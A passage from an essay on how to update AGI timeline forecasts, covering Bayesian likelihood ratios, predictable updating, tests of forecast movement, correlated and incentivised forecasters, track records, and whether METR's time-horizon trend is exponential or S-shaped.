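An expected success counts in favour of AGI in the coin example, while an on-trend year counted against it in the first example, because the likelihood ratios differ. If all three successes are going to happen, the first is certain. If they aren't, the first still has a 59% chance, because the run may break later. The first success is therefore 1.7 times as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't. In the first example, an on-trend year had a 40% chance if AGI was near and a 50% chance otherwise, a ratio of 0.8. Both examples follow the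 same rule, but the coin example assumes that AGI only needs things to keep going as expected, while the first assumes that a speed-up is more likely if AGI is near.

A forecaster can reasonably hold both assumptions about different dates. AGI by 2029 might require a sudden acceleration, while AGI by 2033 might require only the present pace. A year of steady progress would then lower the first probability and raise the second. In the Redwood Research post, the author sees a reasonable case that 2025 should raise the chance of fully automating AI research by 2033, because it supports extending METR's trend at a fairly fast doubling time, but thinks the absence of unusually fast progress outweighs this evidence.

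People who replied to the commenter doubted that a new model is much like a coin toss, because we know the chance of heads but nobody knows the chance that the next model will stay on trend. One of them also pointed out that a model can be better than its predecessor and still fall well short of the trend. I think this second objection matters more for everyday talk about timelines, where people often treat "it's better than the last one" as news. Almost everyone, including those who expect AGI in 2100, expects a new model to be better than the last one, so learning only that it is better should hardly change anyone's forecast. The coin argument applies to successes that might well not have happened.

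### Small rises and rare falls

If a forecaster's probability of AGI by some date rises a little every year, onlookers may tell her to make the whole change at once. Yudkowsky makes this complaint sharply in a Facebook post that Gregory Lewis quotes. He describes watching other people slowly make predictable updates that he had made six years earlier, and suggests that a sane person's beliefs should move in random directions.

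Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that only the average of a forecaster's future probabilities has to equal her present one. Her forecast needn't be as likely to rise as to fall. His example is the 2022 French presidential election. In January, he thought Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of winning. The next piece of news would probably be good for Macron, because good news is more common for candidates who are going to win. Good news might raise Lewis's forecast to 63%, while bad news would surprise him more and might lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad, because a two-in-three chance of gaining three points balances a one-in-three chance of losing six. If Macron then won, Lewis's forecast would most likely have risen in small steps.

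*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* gives an example from AI in which worry rises simply because time passes. Someone believes that AI will end in catastrophe unless a researcher first works out how to make it safe, and that this could happen at any time. Each month without a solution makes her slightly more worried, while a convincing solution would remove most of her worry at once. Her worry can rise for years without any mistake on her part, and if she jumped ahead to the level it seems to be heading towards, she would be ignoring the chance of a solution.

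The post allows that people should sometimes change their forecast all at once. If someone thought dangerous AI was far off only because of one obstacle, and an AI system gets past it, she shouldn't shift her forecast by only a few points and look for another obstacle. A reader adds that steady drift in a forecast can also be a sign that it has moved too far. When acquaintances announce one after another that they now believe something, each announcement seems to be new evidence, though they may all have read the same paper. If they have, the right correction is to move the forecast part of the way back.

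A run of small changes in one direction is only weak evidence that a forecaster updates too slowly, because forecasters who update at the right speed can produce one too. Lewis thinks one needs a record over many questions to tell the difference. If events to which a person gives 80% happen about 80% of the time, in both her early and her later forecasts, then she isn't updating too slowly, even if her forecasts change smoothly.

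Lewis is just as doubtful about people who take credit when the crowd moves towards them. Suppose that a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, and one forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time he sees the crowd move towards his forecast. Yet his average penalty under the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180, because his one miss raises his penalty by more than the other nine forecasts lower it. The same caution applies to someone who gave a short AGI timeline years ago and has seen others move closer to it. They may have moved because he was right, but their movement doesn't measure how accurate his forecast was.

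In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a simple limit on how much a person can expect her probability of something to rise. She should think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. If she thought these outcomes were more likely than that, they alone would bring the average of her expected future probabilities above her present one. So someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance should think it at most 20% likely that she will ever give it 50%. The coin example exactly meets this limit, because a probability of 51.2% has a 51.2% chance of rising to 100%, which is almost double.

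Carlsmith worries that many people, himself included, break the limit because what they already expect doesn't feel real to them. He is writing about the risk of catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model, which he calls GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should therefore be 42%. But while the model is still an abstraction, she may well say 10%. When it arrives and is as smart as she expected, her probability jumps to 50%. She feels that she has learned something, but 32 of those 40 percentage points should have been in her forecast before the release.

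He found this mistake in his own work. In an earlier report he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% once such AI existed. But when he imagined facing such a machine, he expected to be much more worried. He thinks that when a past forecast looks foolish, it is better to say "oops" and correct it than to keep the old number for the sake of consistency.

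A forecaster can check her timeline in the same way before the next model comes out. She writes down how capable she expects the model to be, and what date she would give for AGI if it turns out to be exactly that capable. If that date is much earlier than her current one, then either she thinks there is a real chance that the model will disappoint her and make her date much later, or her current date is wrong. This takes ten minutes and is probably more useful than a long argument after the release.

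Sometimes a person should expect to become more confident in an outcome she thinks is unlikely. Carlsmith takes an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile on, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely you will see no sign, and your chance of dying will rise to 10%, even though you still expect to live. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive but is unlikely to do great harm may expect to become more worried for a while, but she shouldn't expect to go from 8% to 50%.

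### Another year without AGI

The three-hypothesis example left out that the forecaster also learns in 2027 that AGI hasn't arrived. She gave 20% to the five years before 2032. If she spread that evenly, she put 4 points on 2027, and she loses them when the year ends without AGI. Her probability for "near" falls from 20% to 16 of the remaining 96 points, or 16.7%, before she considers the year's progress. An on-trend year then lowers it to 14%, and a fast year raises it to 29%. Waiting alone makes her a little more doubtful about AGI by a fixed date, and the year's progress has to make up for that before it can bring her date forward.

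Lewis discusses forecasts of events that could happen at any time, such as the outbreak of a war. The forecaster in the first section who gave every year the same 6.7% chance treated AGI this way. In January 2025, she put the chance of AGI by January 2035 at 50%. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later, her forecast for the same deadline falls to 46%. It falls to 29% after five years without AGI and 6.7% after nine. These falls are predictable, but they are balanced by the small chance each year that the forecast jumps to 100%. A forecaster who started at zero because she expected the falls would be overconfident.

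Her median wait stays at ten years throughout, so "always N years away" can be a consistent forecast. With a constant yearly chance *h*, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The median wait is the *n* that makes this one half, so it depends only on *h*. A yearly chance of 5% gives a median wait of 13.5 years, and 25% gives 2.4 years. Years already spent waiting don't shorten it, just as five tails in a row don't make a coin more likely to land heads on the next toss.

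One reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* found it suspicious that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted something much like AGI in two to three years and was still predicting the same wait 20 months later. That would be damning if he had been confident of a particular date. But if he had meant that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in any given year, there was a 62% chance that it wouldn't arrive within 20 months, and he would have had no reason to change how long he expected to wait.

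To keep saying "three years away" through a decade without AGI, and without other evidence, a forecaster would have to be certain that the yearly chance is 25%, and nobody is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 25% or 5%. Her median wait is about five years. The chance of ten years without AGI is 5.6% if the yearly chance is 25%, and 60% if it is 5%. After ten such years, she therefore thinks there is only a 9% probability that the yearly chance is 25%, and her median wait has grown to about 12 years. Someone who still says "three years away" isn't breaking any rule of probability, but he needs other evidence, such as rapid progress, to offset the evidence from those ten years.

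### Testing a record of forecasts

So far, the rule about averages limits what a forecaster may expect. To test what she has actually done, economists have turned it into a statistic. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who change their minds a lot ought, on average, to be getting surer. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and zero when the answer is known. For anyone who updates correctly:

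expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

Their example is the chance that two fair coins both land heads. It starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

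The chain of three successes also passes the test once the runs that fail are counted. In the run that succeeds, the probability climbs from 51% to 64%, 80% and 100%, and the squared changes add up to only 0.08, although the uncertainty falls by 0.25. The runs that fail have much more movement and bring the average up to 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that small movement in a single series of forecasts can never show that someone updates badly, but very large movement can. Someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.1.

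They applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people changed their forecasts by 20% more than what they learned justified. This can happen when people overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew. Forecasters who changed their forecasts too much for one event tended to do the same for others. These results don't show how AGI forecasters behave, but they are a reason not to assume that people who change their forecasts slowly are the ones making the mistake.

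An AGI forecaster could take the test if she repeatedly published her probability of AGI by a fixed date, under a fixed definition. Say she gives 20%, then 35%, 25%, 45% and 40%. Her movement, which is the sum of her squared changes, is 0.075, and her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24. If she were updating correctly, her uncertainty would on average fall by as much as her movement. But four changes by one person prove very little. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test until the total movement in the data reaches 3, which would take 40 series like hers. The series should also be independent, but AGI forecasters are all reacting to the same models.

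Most forecasters publish a median date instead, which can't go straight into the formula. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the size of a change has a fixed meaning, but the meaning of a change in date depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. A five-year move is large for someone who was sure of the date to within two years and small for someone whose forecast covered a century. Augenblick and Rabin show that even for averages, any series could come from correct updating if the forecaster also allowed for rare and extreme outcomes. To check the updating, one would need to know how spread out the forecast was, because the expected squared movement in its average should equal the expected fall in its variance.

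A median isn't an average, so conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to it. In the earlier example, a person gives 60% to AGI in 2035 and 40% to 2135, so her median is 2035. If she will learn tomorrow which date is right, her median will then be 2035 with a chance of 60% and 2135 with a chance of 40%, which averages to 2075. She can therefore expect her median to move forty years later, even though her forecast today needs no correction.

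## Other people's forecasts as evidence

Most people who hear that AGI timelines are shortening haven't studied AI progress themselves, so they rely on forecasters, much as patients rely on doctors. A doctor can tell you a lot if they have seen your X-ray and you haven't. But if five doctors have looked at the same X-ray, the fifth opinion mostly protects you against a mistake by the other four. To learn something from forecasters who shorten their timelines, a listener needs to know what evidence they have seen and whether each has seen different evidence.

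### How forecasts moved from 2023 to 2026

A crowd's average forecast can move because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. The April 2026 chart of repeat forecasters avoids this problem by following individuals. It covers people who had forecast AGI at least twice, with specific dates, some indication of their uncertainty and roughly similar definitions. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, those who moved their dates later included Dario Amodei and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier that year. In early 2026, everyone who revised their dates, including the chart's author, moved them earlier again.

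The author rounded the forecasts to four points in time and had to guess how wide some people's ranges were, so the chart shows the direction of changes more reliably than their size. It also leaves out anyone who published only once. People whose views haven't changed have little reason to publish again, so the chart probably overrepresents those who change their minds.

On Metaculus, the forecasts for both AGI questions moved earlier between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, but by very different amounts. These are the medians at several dates:

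| Date | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The July figure comes from Anthony's (2020) Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the February figure comes from a copy that Longterm Wiki saved. In the second half of 2025, the median for the easier question moved to a date more than five months later. Over the following year it moved only six weeks earlier, while the median for the harder question moved 31 months earlier. A reader who followed only the easier question would have thought little happened in 2026.

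The spread of the harder forecast also narrowed. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028 and a 75% chance by June 2045. In the later forecast, those dates are March 2028 and October 2036. The first date moved about half a year earlier, and the second almost nine years earlier. So users mostly became less confident that AGI is far away, and only slightly more confident that it is imminent.

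In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for AGI dates for the first time, so the survey can't show whether panelists had moved their dates. It did repeat a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But after the same nine months of AI news, 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

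Moods changed faster than these averages. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, Karpathy tried newer agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was finishing a video on why timelines had lengthened, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it. His own timeline then shortened by about a year, which he thinks is typical of people who follow AI closely.

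Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence and asked which parts had surprised him. He had expected the time horizon to keep doubling every four months, and it did, so that trend did not change his forecast date. The AI Futures Project had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, so much the same trend gave its forecasters a reason to change theirs.

### What went into two revisions

A forecaster may move her date because she has learned something about AI, because she has found a better way to turn what she already knew into a date, or because she has changed what the date refers to. These reasons should affect other people's forecasts differently. A corrected calculation, for example, matters to people who relied on the original, but gives no one else a reason to expect AGI sooner.

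In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason the team gives is new evidence from METR, whose tests showed that new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. The team also switched to a newer version of METR's tests, on which the trend is faster, and found a shorter doubling time when it reanalyzed the older results. Separately, Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon at 80% success that he thinks an automated coder needs from three years of work to one.

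A rough calculation shows how much each change could contribute. The best 80% horizon in April 2026, before METR added Claude Mythos Preview, was about 1.5 hours. If growth is exponential, the wait in months is:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 66 | 48 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 57 | 42 |

Together the two changes shorten the wait by 24 months. The faster doubling alone would shorten it by 18 months, and the lower requirement alone by 9. Kokotajlo's actual forecast moved by only about a year and a half, partly because the group's model lets growth speed up over time and so gives shorter waits throughout. Still, about a third of his shift may have come from a new opinion about what the milestone requires.

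He lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This may count the model twice, since its test results had already helped shorten his estimate of the doubling time. The lower requirement is justified only if Opus 4.6 was more useful than he would have expected from a model with its horizon. It may have been, because coding agents were selling extremely well by then. The update mentions no lower requirement for Lifland, whose forecast moved about as far.

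In August 2026 the group's dates again moved slightly earlier. Lifland and colleagues explained that from then on their forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They had previously been unclear about this, and some of them had already been assuming it. Anyone who had allowed for a slowdown could now publish an earlier date without having learned anything new. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also report in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the public model on the group's website now opens with Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's. Kokotajlo expects earlier dates, so someone who visited the site before and after the switch could have seen the date move earlier even though neither man had changed his mind.

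Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research revised his forecast in the other direction in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. At the start of that year, he gave the full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45%, which raised the chance he gave to 2029 through 2032 from 25% to about 30%.

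His milestone had not changed, and most of the revision came from evidence. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. That was fast, but he had thought something much faster was plausible. He then worked back from 2029. He expected full automation to come well over a year after AI systems could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, so they would need to reach that point by about the start of 2028. The time horizon would have to double every 96 days to get there, and he expected it to double every 170. He thought there was about a one in four chance of AI systems reaching that point in time, and that even if they did, the remaining steps would probably take too long.

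By April 2026 he had changed direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he gave just under a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, a company would do better to fire everyone in AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. That was about double his previous figure, but the previous figure was for full automation. He now gave full automation perhaps a 26% chance by the same date. So about four points of the fifteen-point rise came from the change of milestone, and the other eleven from what he had seen and how he interpreted it.

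He had seen two rounds of new models each beat his expectations, and AI systems complete software projects that would take people months, when a program could easily check the results. He now thought the 50% time horizon on such projects was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be four times as long. He also reported evidence against short timelines, mainly that AI systems had poor judgement and were improving at it more slowly. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on the Alignment Forum adds that the projects were easy to split up and delegate, and would expect less impressive results on work that nobody could hand to a large team of people who lack the context.

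Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% to 26% in about fifteen months. He says his numbers aren't very stable, and that he had moved towards longer timelines in the week before publishing just by thinking more about the question. A change of two or three points in his forecast therefore doesn't mean much.

### When many forecasts are one piece of evidence

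When ten forecasters shorten their timelines in the same quarter, their revisions are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because AGI forecasters study the same few measurements and many of them use each other's work. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions that one of METR's researchers had published a timelines model, a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. The AI Futures model, in turn, used METR's measurements of the time horizon. Anyone who consults METR's chart, the AI Futures forecast and the METR researcher's model has therefore mostly seen one set of data.

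People also defer to each other. In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI speeds up programmers at AI companies by a factor of 2, and thought an automated coder would correspond to a factor of about 20. In the group's simple model, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so it has to go from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower. That moves the automated coder from about 15 months away to about 21. Taking their opinion into account may well make his forecast more accurate, but it also means his forecast is no longer an independent check on theirs. Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* with Kokotajlo and Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's site.

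Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date "independently", and he became somewhat more confident. The methods were based on the time horizon, the speed-up of programmers and the revenue of AI companies. Their agreement is some evidence for the date, but better coding agents would improve all three measures at once, and he chose the settings for all three himself. In the update, the team concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though its members tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings.

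Statisticians have a formula for how much a crowd's agreement is worth. Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes an error of typical size σ, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Then:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

number of independent forecasters the crowd is worth = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors, ρ, is 0.5, ten forecasters provide as much evidence as 1.8 forecasters whose errors are unrelated, and a hundred provide as much as 1.98. Adding more forecasters never raises this number above 1/ρ, which here is two. Nobody has measured this correlation for AGI forecasters or can measure it until AGI arrives, but 0.5 doesn't seem high for people who extrapolate from the same chart.

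Forecasters who share evidence can still disagree about dates. FutureSearch (2025) helped to write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, yet it predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model in April 2026, and their dates were about two years apart. But both had moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in the same quarter, largely for the same reasons. A claim that timelines are shortening is about such revisions, and forecasters are less independent in their revisions than in their dates.

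A careful listener can count the same evidence repeatedly when she updates on other people's forecasts. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that AGI will arrive before 2032, or odds of 1 to 4. She sees METR's chart and judges that a trend this fast is three times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Her odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Over the next month, five forecasters she respects announce that they have shortened their timelines. She treats each announcement as 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near, so the five together raise her odds to 5.7 to 1, or 85%. But all five were reacting to the chart, which she had already counted. If they knew nothing else, she should have stayed at 43%.

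The correct calculation asks how likely the announcement was, given that she and the forecaster have both seen the chart:

new odds = old odds × ratio for the chart × ratio for the announcement, given the chart

The last ratio is 1 if the forecaster, given what the chart showed, would have announced the same thing whether AGI is near or far. It is above 1 if he has also tested an unreleased model. It can also be above 1 if he is better at reading such charts than she is, but then she should replace her reading with his instead of multiplying the two together. Someone who has never seen the chart can learn roughly what it shows from the first announcement, but she learns much less from the second and third.

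The forecaster who made the April 2026 chart treated other people's past updates as evidence that he should update too. That can be sensible, since they may know things he doesn't. But if they then see from his chart that everyone's timelines are getting shorter and shorten their own in response, the next edition will show a stronger shift without any new facts to support it.

Selection adds to the problem. Publishing an AGI forecast every quarter takes a lot of work, and people who expect AGI in 2100 seldom bother. The public therefore hears mostly from forecasters who already thought AGI might come soon and who build models in which a faster trend leads to an earlier date, and seldom from people who doubt that the trend measures progress towards AGI. When the trend speeds up, nearly all the published forecasts will move earlier.

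### Forecasters with something to gain

Heads of AI companies benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe that AGI is close. Well-known sceptics have built their reputations on saying that it isn't, and some work on rival approaches that would look better if the current one failed. Even an honest forecast is weak evidence if the forecaster would probably have made it whatever the facts were.

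Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company head would predict AGI within five years with a probability of 95% if it were that near and 80% if it weren't. His prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which moves a listener's probability that AGI is near from 50% to 54%. A sceptic with the opposite bias who says that AGI is far off moves it from 50% to 46%. If the company head instead says that AGI is more than five years away, the listener's probability should fall from 50% to 20%, because he had a 5% chance of saying this if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. A sceptic who concedes that AGI is near should raise it from 50% to 80%.

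By this standard, Amodei's move to a later date in 2025 was more informative than his earlier predictions that AGI was close. Karpathy's praise for coding agents was informative for the same reason, although he was talking about programming, not AGI as a whole. The AI Futures Project became famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title, so it also had something at stake when its members publicly moved their dates later through most of 2025.

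People at AI companies have a stake in these forecasts, but their views can still be worth hearing because they see models before the public does. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research sooner than they themselves do. They argue that if nobody at the companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. This is right in principle, but AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few would probably be this optimistic in any case. It would be more useful to know what share of researchers expect it, and whether that share has grown.

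Anthropic has at least made a prediction that could soon be proven wrong. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected it to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. If he is right, people should trust the company's later forecasts less, but if powerful AI arrives on Anthropic's schedule, those who dismissed the prediction as marketing should lose credibility.

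### How accurate forecasts have been

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates were still to come. Armstrong and Sotala also reported no difference between experts' predictions and other people's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a misread column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. Their data are still a good reason to distrust a confident date, but don't show that expertise is useless.

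Crowds have also been wrong. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 passed without it, and the median forecast is now September 2027. One missed median proves little, because even a perfect forecaster's median is too early half the time. Still, people who saw the forecast get nearly 17 years earlier in about a year might easily have expected that trend to continue, but the forecast has since moved later.

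For a 2020 question, Metaculus users also predicted what AGI date the site's top forecasters would be giving on 1 July 2022. When the question closed in late April 2022, the users' median answer was May 2035. About nine weeks later, the top forecasters' date was June 2030, earlier than the whole middle half of the predicted range. One would expect roughly this of forecasters who use evidence well, since they can't know in advance what will change their minds.

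Track records for long-range forecasts are rare because someone has to wait for the outcomes. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examines predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes. So some knowledge remains useful for decades, depending on the subject. But nuclear programmes and border changes have happened many times, so forecasters can look up how often they occur, while AGI has no such history.

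Over shorter periods, panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looked at 38 questions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts had answered in 2022. By mid-2025, the two groups had done about equally well across all subjects, but both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025.

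The institute's 2026 panel did something similar. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' forecast for 2026 implied a doubling time of about seven months, in line with METR's older trend. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implied that each later doubling would take more than two years. Medians for separate questions may not match any one expert's forecast, but these suggest that many experts expected a sharp slowdown to begin soon.

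The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario against events. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, explains that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so the grades are partly a test of his forecast. In April 2026, the group estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, its estimate was 70% to 90%, but it had dropped some older predictions in between, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the two figures are not fully comparable. The group's largest error concerned how much the public would care about AI. It also considers the mid-2026 part of the scenario less accurate, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

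Kokotajlo also uses these grades to forecast. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This method is simple and better than ignoring the record, but most of what the group has graded so far comes before the point in the scenario where AI systems take over AI research and progress gets much faster. If AI helps research less than the scenario assumes, real progress could continue at 75% of the scenario's speed for two years and then fall far behind.

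Lifland's experience is a warning about models of this kind. When the group published *AI 2027*, its model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought something was probably missing from the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He still adds time to the current model's prediction, but he adds less than before because the group has tested this model more thoroughly.

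A good short-range record shows that a forecaster understands the field and doesn't exaggerate her confidence. It is weaker evidence for her AGI date, because people with very different dates can make the same predictions for next year. Suppose two forecasters both expect the time horizon to double every four months through 2027. One thinks a one-year horizon is enough for AGI, so she expects it before 2030. The other thinks AGI also needs a kind of judgement that nobody knows how to train, and expects it around 2050. If the horizon grows as they predict, both will get excellent scores, which won't help us choose between their dates. To learn who is right, someone would have to ask them a question that they disagree on and that will soon be settled, such as whether AI systems will improve as quickly at running a shop as at writing software.

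A bad short-range record is somewhat more informative, depending on the reason for the mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, provided it comes this century, and they expected AI to reach the eight-hour horizon within a few years of the forecast. If they only underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software, correcting the error might make their AGI date three or four years earlier. But if they were too late because they expect all AI progress to slow down soon, the mistake probably also affects their forecast for the twenty years after 2030, and their AGI date should move much more.

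## Telling lasting growth from growth that will level off

Forecasters who agree on how fast AI has improved can still disagree about whether it will soon slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected a slowdown after 2026, while the AI Futures Project expected the time horizon to keep doubling. More measurements usually can't settle the disagreement until a slowdown is well under way, because growth that will later level off looks exponential at first.

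### How far an S-curve falls below an exponential

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. Call its ceiling *L*, its early growth rate *r*, and the time when it reaches half the ceiling *t₀*. Then:

logistic = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t₀*)))

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 makes almost no difference. That leaves an ordinary exponential:

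exponential = *L* × e^(*r*(*t* − *t₀*))

Dividing the first by the second gives:

logistic / exponential = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*t* − *t₀*))) = 1 − logistic / *L*

So the percentage by which the S-curve falls below the matching exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. Its growth rate falls from its initial value by the same percentage. The table shows this for a quantity that initially doubled every four months.

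| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at that moment | Time left to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 months | None |

A year before the midpoint, then, someone would have to notice a shortfall of about a tenth, and METR's measurements are much too rough for that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. If an exponential had predicted exactly 214, the true figure could still be 117, which is 45% lower. An S-curve that far below its exponential has reached 45% of its ceiling, which here would be about 258 minutes. GPT-5's result alone was therefore compatible with the time horizon levelling off at a little over four hours or not levelling off at all.

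Better measurements would help less than one might expect. If a result accurate to within 10% fell on the trend, it would rule out only ceilings below about ten times the present level. With a four-month doubling time, exponential growth would reach that level in 13 months.

Testing more models helps, but they all attempt the same tasks, and METR's intervals mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the set. An unlucky choice of tasks tends to shift similar models' results in the same direction, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the intervals suggest, but the error doesn't average out as new models arrive. The choice of tasks mattered a great deal in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for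 GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results: steady exponential growth in the horizon, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but the curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the others always reach it eventually. A METR researcher objected that some of the curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The author added the older results, and all four still fit about equally well.

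METR fits an exponential. On its time horizons page, it says a logistic fits poorly because it has seen no evidence of slowing. But the formula above shows that a logistic with a distant ceiling also fits such data well. METR's other reason is stronger. With only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

### Has the doubling time stayed the same?

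Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so one check is whether the doubling time in METR's trend has stayed the same. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend over three periods. The 2019 figure for the enlarged set still relies on older results for models released before 2023.

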